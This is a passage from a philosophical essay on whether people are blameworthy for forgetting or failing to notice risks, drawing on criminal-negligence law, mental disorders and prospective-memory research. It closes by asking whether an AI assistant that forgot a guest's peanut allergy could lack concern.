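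Clarke answers that Ann and Marie killed people and did not merely fail a maths quiz. This answer is weak by itself, because the amount of harm a failure does can't determine what kind of failure it is. If it could, the nurse whose fingers gave way would be morally to blame for dropping the baby. Clarke needs his further claim that Ann's inattention was a fault of will, but Björnsson can accept that the inattention was irrational while denying that irrationality makes guilt fitting.

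Another weakness of skill blame is that it has nothing to do with the victim. A driving examiner could criticise Ann's observation at junctions as fittingly as the passenger's family could, and the criticism would not explain why she should visit the family. Björnsson could add Tannenbaum's idea of repair. Ann could then tell the family that she wronged them by failing at something she can normally do, and that she owes them whatever she can do to make up for it. This is probably the best that anyone who thinks her blameless can offer, but it sounds very much like an admission of guilt.

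### The child in the bath

Criminal negligence makes people liable to punishment for risks they did not notice. Many legal theorists think that the state may punish only the blameworthy, so for them, who may be punished for a lapse depends on who is to blame for it.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would not punish anyone for negligence. In an example from their 2009 book *Crime and Culpability*, two self-absorbed, socially ambitious parents leave their small child in a running bath while they greet their dinner guests. They forget about the child, who drowns. By Alexander and Ferzan's own standard, these parents show insufficient concern for others. But they write that "culpability entails control", and people do not control a risk they are unaware of. If the parents had thought of the bath and gone on talking, they would have been reckless, and Alexander and Ferzan would have allowed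 them to be punished.

Alexander and Ferzan challenge their readers to try thinking of something they are not thinking of but should be. Clarke suggests asking oneself whether there is anything one should be thinking of. That helps only a little, because the parents would have had to think of asking. Alexander and Ferzan also argue that we all constantly fail to notice a great many things, so nobody could obey an instruction to notice everything that bears on other people's safety. They are right, but Clarke's standard does not require this. A lapse violates it only if it is substandard for a person with those abilities in that situation, and most parents are well able to keep a running bath in mind.

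Ferzan's own account of freedom makes her position harder to defend. Ingram points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy* that Ferzan thinks people can be responsible even if everything they do has prior causes, and that the only control she requires is a "general capacity to be guided by reason". The parents had that capacity all evening. Ferzan also mentions acting intentionally, and she could say that they never intentionally exposed the child to danger. But her argument would then depend on requiring awareness, and she would need to justify that requirement without appealing to control.

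### What the Model Penal Code asks

The Model Penal Code, a model statute on which many American states have drawn, does allow punishment for negligence. Under its definition, a person is negligent if:

1. she should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but is not; and
2. her failure to perceive it is a "gross deviation from the standard of care that a reasonable person would observe" in her situation.

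This definition covers the size of the risk, whether anything justified it, and how far the defendant fell below a standard, but not why she fell below it. A jury could convict the bath parents without deciding whether they were vain or merely exhausted, and it could convict a devoted father who forgot his baby in the car. According to *Punishment and Blame* (2013), criminal codes normally classify negligence as a mental state but often define it to include grossly deficient conduct or skill. The legal theorist Peter Westen reads "reasonable" as standing for a judgment about whether the defendant's failure to notice the risk showed enough disregard for others to deserve condemnation. Jurors may well understand the word that way, but the definition does not require them to.

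Westen and Anthony Duff would make disregard the explicit test. Duff would punish inadvertence that shows indifference to other people, while Westen would punish inadvertence that shows disregard for the public values behind the law. Ingram supports their position with Arpaly's theory of moral concern, and proposes that jurors ask whether someone with all the defendant's mental and physical traits, but an appropriate level of moral concern, would have noticed the risk.

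Ingram's example is C.D. Pepsi, an oil refinery owner who is diabetic and forgetful and has slept badly. At a meeting, he decides to lay off a quarter of the kerosene department's staff, unaware that this will endanger those who remain. An explosion later kills five of them. The test is to imagine a Pepsi who is just as diabetic, forgetful and tired, but who cares enough about his workers. If that concern would have led the imagined Pepsi to ask about safety, the real one is culpable. If his illness would have distracted him too, the jury should acquit. Clumsiness can likewise excuse a defendant, but greed, arrogance and racism cannot. Even Pepsi's tiredness does not excuse him if a man who cared enough would have avoided arriving at the meeting so tired.

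Under this test, jurors would probably convict the bath parents. They would have to leave the parents' self-absorption out of the comparison, and without it the guests would have been much less of a distraction. They would acquit a loving father who forgets his baby. On Clarke's view, both the father and the bath parents are blameworthy, but that alone does not mean the state should punish them. Ingram himself says blameworthiness may be necessary for punishment without being sufficient, and Watson's opinion of the hot-car parents is an example of forgiving without prosecuting.

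Alexander and Ferzan object to Westen that people do not control how much concern they have. Westen invites this objection because he defends his test partly by saying that it does not condemn people for what they can't help. Ingram advises giving up the idea that blame requires control, since Arpaly thinks that nobody chooses what to care about and that we can be to blame anyway. This position is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who already thinks control matters. A better answer is that a reckless driver did not choose to care so little about pedestrians either, and Alexander and Ferzan would still punish him.

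If Pepsi's memory is so poor that he would have missed the risk however much he cared, the concern test implies that he isn't to blame for missing it, even if he despises his workers. This is an odd result, but Ingram can accept it because he thinks people are to blame for what they do and not for their characters.

Confining the test to negligence is harder. The Code ranks purpose as the most culpable mental state, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. But Ingram recounts an example of Arpaly's in which John and Tim each absent-mindedly pocket your pen during a heated discussion. John would have left the pen alone if he had been paying attention, so his distraction makes him less blameworthy. Tim would have taken it anyway, so he is as blameworthy as if he had known what he was doing. Antill (2025) argues that someone who kills reluctantly but on purpose will often show more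 concern for the victim than a callous person who kills recklessly or even negligently. Anyone who makes concern the test of criminal negligence therefore needs to explain why concern should not reorder the whole list.

### Negligence and mere inadvertence

Matt King (2009), in *The Problem with Negligence*, argues that negligent people are not responsible for the harm they do, because negligence is only a more dangerous form of something we already excuse. He compares two cases. Nate is backing out of his driveway, thinking about his meetings and half listening to a radio commercial. He doesn't see a child walking to school, and hits him, breaking his leg. Lenny is at a party where people are lying on the floor to watch a movie. He gets up for a soda and, distracted by the movie, steps on a friend's hand. We tend to hold Nate responsible and excuse Lenny, but King can find no difference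 between them that justifies this. Both should have looked where they were going, and both had a general duty to take care.

Nate did much more harm than Lenny, but King denies that the amount of harm affects whether someone is responsible. He imagines two women who act out of hatred. Deirdre beats a woman with a baseball bat, and Fran pulls another woman's pants down and makes her fall. Deirdre is more blameworthy, but each is fully responsible for what she did. So if inadvertence excuses Lenny, it must excuse Nate too. King concludes that negligence is inadvertence when the expected harm is high, either because the harm would be serious or because it is likely. Careless target practice is negligent in the middle of Manhattan but may be merely inadvertent in the middle of Montana.

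King also denies that Nate's quality of will could make him responsible. One careless morning is poor evidence that Nate lacks concern, especially if he has always driven carefully and likes the child. But a lack of concern could still have caused his lapse, even if nobody could prove it. Defenders of the quality-of-will view can also agree that many negligent people are blameless, because they never claimed that negligence is enough for blame. King moved closer to their view in a 2021 chapter, where he distinguishes people who never took in the relevant information from those who took it in but unconsciously suppressed it in favour of what they were doing. He holds that the suppression can reflect insufficient care for others, and that the second group is culpable.

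Anyone who wants to blame Nate even if he cares enough needs a different reply, and the best one is to deny that Lenny is fully excused. Lenny can normally cross a room without stepping on people, so he fell short of Clarke's standard too. King says we might snap "Watch where you're going!" at either man. His comparison of Deirdre and Fran also explains why we let Lenny off so easily. Lenny can be as responsible as Nate and still have very little to be blamed for, because a hand that has been stepped on soon stops hurting.

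King foresees this reply and raises two difficulties for it. The first is that responsibility for inadvertent harm would need a different explanation from responsibility for deliberate harm. But Raz explains both by a person's powers of responding to reasons, which sometimes work and sometimes fail. The second is that nobody deserves praise for doing good inadvertently, so it seems strange to blame people for doing harm that way. The capacity view can explain this difference, because someone who does harm by accident may have failed to use an ability to respond to reasons, while someone who does good by accident has not used one. King's argument does not show that Nate is blameless, but it does show that anyone who blames him for a mere lapse should be prepared to blame Lenny a little.

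## Whether impaired attention excuses

Alessandra, Ann and Nate have ordinary powers of attention. Some people often miss things because of conditions such as autism, depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Such a condition can be a lasting part of who someone is, and a person who has it may still care a great deal about others. Sher's theory seems to imply that these people are blameworthy when they overlook something they should have noticed, while the quality-of-will view seems to imply that they are excused.

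Much of the argument is about a dinner party that Gideon Rosen described in 2008. Kleinbart and his wife are out with friends, and he begins what he means to be a funny story about their home life, but it gets more and more personal. His wife becomes distressed, and the other guests notice and are appalled, but Kleinbart carries on without noticing.

In Rosen's own version, Kleinbart misses her distress because he no longer cares about her. A drop in his brain's serotonin has slowly made him indifferent, despite some effort to revive his interest. Rosen expected most people to blame him but argued that they would be wrong to, because Kleinbart had no conscious control over what he cared about or noticed, and he thought he was doing nothing wrong. On Rosen's 2021 account, however, Kleinbart's failure would express an insufficiently good will.

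Hartford and Stein (2024), in *Ignorance, Impairment and Quality of Will*, compare this man with two others who tell the same story. One is autistic and often misses social cues that are obvious to other people. The other has untreated narcissistic personality disorder, which began in a cruel and authoritarian home. He has little empathy for his wife and is enjoying the attention too much to notice how she feels. Hartford and Stein think the autistic man is the least blameworthy and the first man, who is merely indifferent, is the most. They think people have mixed feelings about the narcissist.

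### The argument against Sher

McChesney and Doucet do not discuss Kleinbart, but they argue that Sher's theory goes wrong about people like the autistic version of him:

1. On Sher's condition, people are to blame for ignorance that falls below the relevant standard and comes from their constitutive traits.
2. Some mental disorders involve a person's constitutive traits and also explain the person's ignorance.
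3. Mental disorders sometimes excuse people for such ignorance.
4. So Sher's condition is mistaken, because it sometimes blames people who have an excuse.

The evidence for the second premise comes largely from psychiatrists' diagnostic criteria. A persistent pattern of inattention is the essential feature of ADHD. Autism can make it harder to tell that someone is upset, depression can make it harder to think or concentrate, and anxiety can make a person's mind go blank.

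McChesney and Doucet support the third premise mainly with everyday reactions. You may resent a friend who forgets your birthday, but not once you learn that she is clinically depressed. They also appeal to the criminal law, since many jurisdictions do not hold a defendant responsible if a disorder prevented her from knowing that her act was wrong. This is weaker support because the legal test is about people who were unable to know, while McChesney and Doucet say that none of the conditions they discuss makes it impossible to notice the relevant facts. Sher also doesn't blame anyone for missing what she was unable to recognise.

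McChesney and Doucet argue about excuses, not exemptions, and don't rely on some philosophers' doubts that autistic people are fully responsible agents. They think that people with mental disorders can be to blame in the usual way for ignorance that has nothing to do with the disorder. Someone with bipolar disorder may have no excuse for being careless between episodes. People may also be to blame for a failure they could have foreseen and prevented, for instance by keeping to a routine, but not if the only remedy was a drug they could not afford.

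Sher might deny that a disorder is part of the self, since a first episode of depression disrupts a person's usual ways of thinking rather than sustaining them. A woman in her first episode may therefore have the same defence as the driver with concussion. But then depression would excuse her less the longer it lasted, which seems wrong. People with autism or ADHD also cannot use this defence, because these conditions usually shape how they think from childhood.

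McChesney and Doucet also consider whether a disorder belongs to the self only if the person endorses it on reflection. This proposal is based on Harry Frankfurt's idea that a desire is fully one's own only if one endorses it. They reject it for two reasons. First, many lazy people wish they were not lazy, and we blame them anyway. Second, many autistic people see autism as part of their identity and are proud of it, and they shouldn't lose their excuse because of that pride.

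### When noticing is harder but not impossible

Sher has a better reply, because his standard covers only what a person needed to recognise and could have recognised. Kleinbart needed to recognise that he was humiliating his wife. Whether the autistic Kleinbart could have done so depends on the evidence he had. Suppose he would have stopped at once if she had asked him to, but she only smiled stiffly and looked at her plate, and he can't read such signs while he is talking. Then he could not have recognised her distress from that evidence. He did not fall below the standard, so it doesn't matter that his autism is part of who he is. Clarke's reading supports this reply, since he takes Sher to hold that the standards that apply to someone depend on her cognitive abilities.

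The reply also fits a point that writers on disability often make. *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) objects that philosophers often equate disability with impairment and pathology. Kleinbart's difficulty depends partly on the people around him. All the other guests could see what was happening, and any of them could have told him. Among people who say what they mean, he might have stopped after the first sentence.

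The reply fails when noticing is harder but still possible. Suppose Nadia, who has ADHD, promises to give your cat its medicine while you are away, and forgets. She remembers most such promises, though with more effort than other people need. She would have remembered this one if one thing had been different, such as where she left the bottle, so she could have remembered in Sher's sense, and she needed to. Her inattentiveness is part of who she is and explains why she forgot, so she meets his condition for blame, which takes no account of how hard it was for her to remember. If blame also depends only on how badly someone acted, as Sher says in his earlier book, Nadia is as much to blame as a friend with an excellent memory would be.

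Sher could lower the standard for Nadia, but he refuses to lower it for hasty people. Haste also makes things harder to notice, so he would need a reason to treat the two cases differently. He might say that hasty people often care too little about the harm they could do, whereas ADHD is not a sign of this, but that is the quality-of-will view. Or he might say that ADHD weakens an ability, whereas a hasty person has the ability and doesn't use it. That is close to Clarke's view and doesn't rely on constitutive traits.

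He could also accept that Nadia is fully to blame and add that a kind friend would go easy on her. This has some plausibility, since she may well apologise without mentioning her ADHD. But it treats her ADHD as a reason for mercy, not as even a partial excuse. McChesney and Doucet's argument seems to succeed in cases like Nadia's, but it does not refute Sher about the autistic Kleinbart if Kleinbart really could not read his wife's face.

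### Disorders that affect concern itself

McChesney and Doucet, building on Arpaly and Schroeder and on Angela Smith, argue that a disorder excuses someone when the disorder, not a lack of concern, explains their ignorance. The autistic Kleinbart, for example, may adore his wife, so his ignorance need not come from a lack of concern. Arpaly also excuses an autistic man who hurts someone because he is bad at recognizing feelings, but not one who hurts someone on purpose.

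But some disorders consist partly in not caring about other people. The diagnostic features of narcissistic personality disorder include insensitivity to what others want and need. McChesney and Doucet accept that citing this disorder may be another way of describing a lack of moral concern, in which case the ignorance may well be culpable. They leave open whether there is another reason not to blame the person.

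Lamb (2022), in *Quality of Will Accounts and Non-Culpably Developed Mental Disorders*, argues that their view therefore has the same fault they find in Sher's. His main example is Joe, who grows up in a cruel and neglectful family and develops narcissistic personality disorder as a child, which goes undiagnosed and untreated. As a young adult he finds it extremely difficult to empathise, and his inflated view of himself makes it hard for him to see that he has a problem. He lies to you without regard for how this affects you. You resent it, until a colleague tells you about his past and his disorder. Lamb thinks it would then be unjustly harsh to go on resenting him, though you might still feel upset or insulted.

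Joe's sister Michele develops major depression in adolescence. During her episodes she stops being concerned about her friends, rather than just being too tired to act on her concern. When she thinks about a promise to a friend, she finds it very hard to see it as worth keeping, and she fails to. Lamb thinks resenting her would be a mistake too.

In both cases, the ignorance reflects too little moral concern, the disorder developed and persisted through no fault of the person, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to overcome the difficulty it causes. Lamb also rules out other reasons McChesney and Doucet might give for withholding blame. Joe has the capacity for empathy, so he is not exempt from blame altogether. We can also suppose that he wronged a passing stranger, whose resentment would not affect whether he sought help.

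### Hartford and Stein's reply

Hartford and Stein answer that nothing in Lamb's description distinguishes the narcissistic Kleinbart from the indifferent one, whom Lamb presumably wants to blame. The diagnosis can't separate them, because nobody in this debate thinks a diagnosis excuses by itself. King and May (2018) argue that mental illness affects behaviour in too many ways for any general rule. Arpaly adds that psychiatrists sometimes decide what counts as a disorder on practical grounds, such as whether insurance will then pay for treatment.

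Difficulty does not distinguish the narcissist from the indifferent man either, because it is also hard for a man who has stopped caring about his wife to start again. Lack of fault does not distinguish them either. Hartford and Stein suggest swapping the two men's childhoods, so that the narcissist had kind parents and the indifferent man had a cruel father. The narcissist would still not have chosen his disorder. If someone says that he had every opportunity to become more considerate, they ask why he didn't take it. They think the answer will be that he cared too little, which is what the quality-of-will view blames people for.

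This is a good argument. Lamb could accept its result and excuse Rosen's Kleinbart as well, but then he would be excusing a man for ignoring his wife's feelings because he found it hard to care about them. As Hartford and Stein point out, if Kleinbart offered that explanation on the drive home, his wife might be entitled to resent him more.

Hartford and Stein explain the difference between the three Kleinbarts by distinguishing two kinds of difficulty. External difficulty comes from outside a person's moral attitudes and concerns, as when an autistic man struggles to imagine what someone else is thinking. It mitigates blame because it casts doubt on whether he failed to notice through lack of concern. Internal difficulty comes from the lack of concern itself and does not mitigate blame. The narcissist with the cruel father faces both, since external difficulty in childhood helped cause the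 internal difficulty he has now. They think this is why people have mixed feelings about him, and that those feelings are appropriate.

However, by Hartford and Stein's own rule, external difficulty mitigates blame only if it complicates the inference from what someone did to a lack of concern. The cruelty of Kleinbart's father does not complicate that inference, because it explains why Kleinbart came to care so little and leaves no doubt that he does. On the quality-of-will view, Kleinbart should therefore be as blameworthy as anyone else who cares equally little. Hartford and Stein come close to saying so, since they allow that he could be fully blameworthy even though we have mixed feelings about him. We may have those feelings simply because we are angry with him and also sorry about his childhood.

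Followers of Sher could say the same, so our mixed feelings are not evidence for the quality-of-will view in particular. But these feelings do help to answer Lamb. His argument depends on the claim that resentment towards Joe is inappropriate, and his evidence is that it seems so after you talk to the colleague. If pity and resentment can both be fitting, the colleague may have given you a reason to pity Joe without removing your reason to resent him.

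The narcissistic Kleinbart would be less blameworthy on the quality-of-will view if he cared more than he seems to. People sometimes defend such a man by saying that he is just insecure and afraid of being unloved, and so ask his wife to reconsider his attitudes. Arpaly doubts that this defence excuses much. Insecurity is painful and can partly excuse some behaviour, but past a certain point, someone who keeps relieving it in ways that harm others is showing serious moral indifference. She adds that her verdict might change if scientists found that narcissism had a different cause.

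Michele's case is harder for the quality-of-will view, because few people would want to call her fully blameworthy. Glover, in *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes*, notes that excuses usually work by separating a bad act from the person's character, so it seems strange to excuse someone because an illness has made their character worse. Yet when an illness transforms a person, we are inclined to say that "it is not him but his illness". Hartford and Stein reject this excuse for the narcissistic Kleinbart, who has been the same for decades. It is more plausible for Michele, whose depression comes in episodes.

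Arpaly's account of depression suggests how the quality-of-will view could excuse Michele. In her example, Seth misses a meeting during a depressive episode, although he doesn't believe that going would be pointless. Arpaly proposes that he has a gut-level expectation that nothing he does will do any good. It is like the fear of a woman who can't step onto a glass bridge but happily lets her children run across it. Seth isn't lazy, and he has at least a partial excuse. If Michele's depression works the same way, she may still care about her friends, in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, while feeling that keeping a promise to them will achieve nothing.

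Lamb stipulates that Michele's concern itself is gone, and on that stipulation the quality-of-will view implies that she is blameworthy. But readers may find the stipulation hard to keep in mind. Most of us know depressed people whose concern for their friends returned, or had never really left, and our reluctance to blame Michele may come from thinking of them. Her case is therefore weaker evidence against the view than it first seems, though a defender who accepts the stipulation still has to accept the unattractive result that she is blameworthy.

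### What the capacity view implies

Clarke judges a lapse by what the person is able to do in the situation. If the autistic Kleinbart cannot reliably read a stiff smile while telling a story, his failure to read one is not substandard for him, so he is not to blame. The indifferent Kleinbart is to blame because he can read his wife's face but doesn't, and lack of interest is no excuse. Clarke also accepts that a failure can be at least partly excused when pathology blocks an ability. If the narcissist's disorder does this, he is partly to blame. The capacity view would then put the three men in the order Hartford and Stein propose, with the narcissist actually in the middle rather than fully to blame but pitiable.

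But Clarke then faces the question that Greenberg's two couples raised about which difficulties excuse. He needs to explain why a personality disorder can block an ability when indifference can't. He could say that the indifferent man still has the ability, since he would notice at once if his boss looked offended. Some narcissists may have it too, and on the capacity view they would have no excuse. Others may be poor at reading everybody, including people they want to impress, and they would have at least a partial excuse.

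A similar difficulty arises in law. *Moral responsibility and mental disorder* (Hallett, 2026) examines the insanity defence, mainly in England and Wales, and proposes four conditions under which a disorder may excuse a defendant. One is a defect of reason that makes the person respond weakly, or not at all, to reasons to act otherwise. Joe responds weakly to reasons that concern other people's feelings, so he might qualify if this counts as a defect of reason. But Rosen's Kleinbart responds just as weakly to his wife's feelings, and few people would call his indifference a defect of reason.

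The capacity view handles Nadia's case better. Suppose another friend, who cares about you just as much and has an excellent memory, also forgets to give your cat its medicine. On the quality-of-will view, neither friend is to blame, and Nadia's ADHD matters only as evidence that she didn't forget through indifference. But even if you already know that both friends care, Nadia seems to have more of an excuse, because remembering was harder for her. Clarke can say this, though he would have to treat her ADHD as a partial excuse and not just ask whether she could have remembered. McChesney and Doucet can't, because on their view the friend with the excellent memory needs no further excuse.

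## How to tell a lapse from a lack of concern

You may already know that Nadia cares about you and your cat. More often, people have to judge whether someone cares from what she forgot. Arpaly says that her view explains what makes someone blameworthy but doesn't give a way to find out who is. In her example of the dusty floor, the husband may not see the dust, realise that anyone would mind it, or care, and the floor looks the same in all three cases. Arpaly adds that even a mind-reader would find some cases hard, because people have mixed motives and sometimes believe what suits them. But there can be a fact about why the husband doesn't clean even if his wife never learns it, and he isn't to blame merely because he looks indifferent.

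### Forgetting one's own interests

Gail defended Amina by pointing out that Amina loses her own cheques too. Arpaly calls it the self-interest heuristic to check whether a person behaves the same way when her own interests are at stake. Most people care about their own interests, so someone who forgets even things that affect hers probably has a poor memory, and her forgetting your email is no reason to suspect indifference. The heuristic also works for rudeness. Someone who offends people even when doing so could seriously harm her is more likely to be socially inept, or new to the culture, than someone who slights only people who can't harm her.

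In an invented example, Rita misses 30 per cent of the messages she should answer, whoever sends them and whatever they are about. Hugh misses 5 per cent of the messages he profits from answering and 30 per cent of the rest. Rita looks forgetful and Hugh looks indifferent. But a friend who writes to ask how they are is equally likely to get no reply from either, so he can't tell from one unanswered message whether the person is forgetful or indifferent.

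He would learn more from the profitable messages. Rita is six times as likely as Hugh to miss one, so a single lost cheque is fairly good evidence of forgetfulness. A single cheque cashed on time is hardly evidence of anything, since Hugh would manage that 95 per cent of the time and Rita 70 per cent. Only a run of cheques cashed on time would count against someone. If misses are independent, Hugh has about a 60 per cent chance of dealing with ten profitable messages in a row, and Rita about 3 per cent.

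Even a long record like this would not show that Hugh is to blame. It would show that he remembers better when he stands to gain, but nobody owes every acquaintance as much attention as he gives his own salary. If Hugh missed 7 per cent of the unprofitable messages instead of 30, we would think him normal. Whether the gap is too big depends on how much concern he owes the people who write to him, and we can't work that out from his miss rates. The heuristic is therefore more useful for showing that someone is not to blame than for showing that he is.

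### When the comparison misleads

This test can also excuse people who do lack concern. Arpaly notes that someone who insults his superiors as freely as he insults everyone else may care less about his career than about being authentic or contrary. Similarly, a man who no longer cares much about anything may forget both his friends and his bills because of that, and his record will look like Rita's. It would be better to compare how often he forgets his friends with how often he forgets whatever he still cares about, such as his football team.

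The tasks may also differ in difficulty, and a fair comparison needs tasks that are equally easy to forget. Walter and Meier (2014), in *How important is importance for prospective memory?*, review experiments on prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one has planned. In one pair of experiments, participants rated words and also had to remember to press a key. Telling them to give the key priority helped when they had to press it every two minutes. It made no difference when the signal was one of the words they were rating, perhaps because that signal was hard to miss. A cheque on Hugh's desk is a similarly obvious signal, whereas nothing on the desk prompts him to ask about a friend's operation.

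Reminders cause a similar problem. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, they can reduce memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. Banks and employers send them, but friends mostly don't. If Hugh gets follow-ups to the messages that make him money, he may rarely miss them because of other people's efforts and not his own priorities. But if he sets reminders himself, and only when he stands to gain, they are part of the evidence against him, since people set reminders for what matters to them. Walter and Meier describe a study in which people had to post letters to a researcher on eight set days over eight weeks. Those who expected to be paid posted more of their letters on time, and more of them used reminders.

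Alessandra forgot something important only once, so we have no miss rate to compare. We can ask instead how easily someone who cared would have forgotten the same thing. Björnsson offers some support for this approach. A student who gets an easy question wrong deserves more blame than one who gets a hard question wrong, because it takes a greater shortcoming to explain the mistake. Likewise, it takes a serious lack of concern to forget an injured daughter for a whole weekend of golf, but perhaps none to forget a dog during a few hours of argument. Björnsson also warns that people tend to attribute to character what circumstances explain, so observers who use this test will probably see indifference too often.

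Remorse may not show that forgetting was a mere lapse. Brandimonte and Ferrante (2015), in *Effects of Material and Non-Material Rewards on Remembering to Do Things*, asked people to remember to sign a form as a favour to the experimenter. Those who expected no payment signed 2.8 times on average, those who expected a large payment 2.5 times, and those who expected a small one only 1.7 times. Everyone who failed to sign said they had forgotten, and showed regret. The small payment presumably weakened the wish to do a favour, so people offered it forgot more often without deciding to be less helpful. Blondelle, Quaglino and colleagues (2024), in *I Won't Forget to Do It If It's Important*, found no such drop when they added the promise of ten euros to a reason for helping others. But if Brandimonte and Ferrante are right, a person can forget something because her motive was weak and still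 sincerely regret it.

### How much concern is enough

The quality-of-will view needs a level of concern that people owe. If lacking concern meant only caring less than one could, there would be no mere lapses, assuming that caring more always makes forgetting at least slightly rarer. Björnsson takes the level owed to be the one that morality demands, as do Gunnemyr and Touborg.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who care exactly as much as they should forget 4 per cent of their promises, people who care half as much forget 8 per cent, and people who care twice as much forget 2 per cent. Suppose also that extra concern prevents some lapses and never causes any. Caring twice as much would then have prevented half the lapses of people who care exactly enough, but they didn't owe that much concern, so all their lapses are mere lapses. Among people who care half as much as they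 should, half the lapses would have happened even if they had cared enough. So we may know that someone cares too little and still not know whether that is why she forgot a particular promise.

In this example, forgetting becomes steadily rarer as concern increases, with no abrupt psychological change at 4 per cent. That threshold comes from a moral demand, so the line between a lapse and a lack of concern can be no sharper than the demand, which is probably rather vague. Some cases will be borderline, but a father who doesn't think of his injured daughter all weekend clearly lacks concern.

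Björnsson holds that we can demand less concern from people who would find it harder to care, such as children and people who are exhausted through no fault of their own. This seems right about the parents of a newborn. But he also suggests that this difficulty might reduce the blame that Rosen's Kleinbart deserves for ignoring his wife's distress. If people owe less concern whenever they find it harder to care, a husband could become indifferent to his wife and still care as much as he owes. To avoid this, the demand must stay the same when caring is difficult only because the person doesn't care.

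Whether someone who lapses can still have met the demand to care enough depends on which circumstances we count. Björnsson treats a disposition to pay attention as part of caring, and he suggests measuring its strength by the share of circumstances, within some range, in which it works. Alessandra's tendency to remember the dog is excellent across all the afternoons when she might have had to remember it, but it may be poor across only the hot afternoons with a long dispute about her children. Björnsson raised this problem in his 2022 talk, where he asked which possible situations should count and then turned to the demands that come with taking part in a practice.

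If we judge a parent's concern only by afternoons exactly like the one on which she forgot her child in the car, any lapse will look like a failure to care. To tell lapses from a lack of concern, we have to judge her concern over a wide range of circumstances. Björnsson's reason for making demands about particular circumstances is that people naturally fail in them. Staff rehearse for emergencies, for example, because being good at their jobs on ordinary days isn't enough. But this is a reason to take precautions, and a parent who has never checked the back seat before locking the car may have taken too few precautions and still have loved the child enough.

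### What motivation does for memory

All this assumes that caring improves memory. Walter and Meier conclude that it generally does. Children aged two to four, for example, remembered to buy sweets more often than they remembered to clean the dishes. In an experiment closer to Alessandra's situation, people had to remember to hang up a telephone receiver after a break. Among those who didn't know that the experimenter was expecting an important call, people who spent the break on an interesting activity were much more likely than the others to forget. Hardly anyone who knew about the call forgot, whatever they did during the break. Concern can evidently help people remember a plan despite distraction, which gives some support to those who suspect that Alessandra didn't care enough. But remembering to hang up a receiver during a laboratory session is much easier than remembering a dog through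 hours of argument.

Blondelle and colleagues investigated which part of remembering improves when people have an extra motive. Their 96 participants matched colours on a screen and had to press a special key whenever one of six words appeared. Those motivated by money or the thought of helping patients remembered the key more often. A statistical model of their answers indicated that they were no better at recognising the six words, but were more likely to be ready to act on them. Alessandra's failure was also one of readiness to act, since she knew where the dog was and what it needed. Yet the motivated participants did not rate the task as more important than the others did. If a motive can affect attention without affecting such ratings, asking people how much they care is a poor way to find out why they forgot.

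The participants with an extra motive were also slower at matching colours. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar slowdown in *High Social Motivation Can Promote Time-Based Prospective Memory Performance*. Their participants compared letters on a screen and had to press a key when a minute had passed. Those who believed that the experimenter's graduation depended on their remembering succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for people with a weaker reason to help and 72 per cent for people with no special reason. However, they took longer to compare the letters.

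Walter and Meier report studies in which a wish to help improved memory without slowing people down. But when people do slow down, caring enough about one thing to be sure of remembering it leaves less attention for everything else. Alessandra owed attention to her children as well as to the dog. People can't reasonably be morally required to care enough about each of the things they should care about to make forgetting it impossible. So people who care exactly as much as they should will sometimes forget.

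### How often caring people forget

Zhou and colleagues' results show why it is hard to say how often a miss is a mere lapse. People with no special reason to help missed 28 per cent of their key presses, and people with a strong motive missed 13 per cent. If the motive only ever prevented misses, nearly half of the first group's misses would have happened even with it. If the first group owed the experimenter no more than ordinary effort, all of their misses were mere lapses. If they owed as much concern as the strongly motivated group had, just under half were. The experiment doesn't show which they owed. Some of the misses were probably bad timing rather than forgetting, since pressing the key more than five seconds early or late counted as a miss. The researchers also excluded seven participants who had forgotten the task completely. Two of them were in the strongly motivated group, which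 is a clearer sign that motivated people forget.

In *Why do we forget?*, Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026) had 102 students write down two things they intended to do the next day, leaving out routine tasks, each evening for two five-day periods. The students failed to do 565 of the 1,823 things they listed, but gave forgetting as the reason for only 54, about 3 per cent of all their plans. The most common reason, given for 190, was that their priorities had changed. So when someone doesn't do what she planned, she has usually not forgotten it, and "I forgot" may sometimes be a polite way of saying she decided not to do it. However, the students were explaining their own behaviour and may have preferred the more flattering reasons.

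The students were more likely to carry out plans they considered important. If forgetting is often a mere lapse and dropping a plan usually reflects a person's priorities, the forgotten plans should on average have been more important to the students than the dropped ones. The difference was in that direction, but 54 cases were too few to be confident in it.

Rummel, Snijder and Kvavilashvili (2022), in *Prospective memories in the wild*, followed 250 people's plans for five days. A plan's importance best predicted whether they carried it out, followed by the use of a reminder. How generously they divided money with another person did not predict whether they carried out plans that affected others. This is only weak evidence that concern for others makes little difference, because people can be stingy with strangers and devoted to their friends, and because they presumably chose to drop many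 of the plans they didn't carry out. All the predictors together explained about a quarter of the variation. The rest could reflect many mere lapses, but also motives the study didn't measure.

We can't learn much from either study about parents who forget a baby in a hot car. How strongly their forgetting suggests indifference depends partly on how common indifferent parents are. Suppose that one parent in a hundred cares too little, and that such parents are ten times as likely as others to forget the baby. On these numbers, which are also invented, about nine in ten of the parents who forget care as much as they should, because parents who care enough are so much more common. Forgetting something important usually looks more damning than forgetting something trivial, but people may also be less likely to be indifferent to their own child. Indifference to an acquaintance's email is much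 more common, so Ophelia may have had better grounds for suspecting Amina than anyone has for suspecting those parents.

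## Whether an AI system can lack concern

Ines asks an AI assistant to help her plan a dinner party and mentions early on that her guest Tom is severely allergic to peanuts. Forty messages later, after discussing wine and seating, the assistant suggests a menu with satay sauce on the main course. Ines cooks it without thinking, and Tom ends up in hospital. If a friend had planned the menu, she might wonder whether he forgot the allergy or didn't care enough about Tom to keep it in mind. It is less obvious that she can sensibly wonder this about the assistant.

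She might want to know whether the assistant's failure was a lapse or a lack of concern, or whether she would be justified in resenting it. We already separate these questions with small children. A four-year-old who sees that her brother is hurt and goes on playing may not care that he is hurt, while one who leaves the garden gate open may have forgotten what her father told her. Their parents would respond differently to the two, but wouldn't hold either child morally at fault as they would an adult. An AI system might likewise be exempt from blame even though its failure was of one kind and not the other. People often take this exemption for granted. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tognazzini lists things we might mean by calling Joliet responsible for shooting her son, including that she is not "a cleverly disguised automaton".

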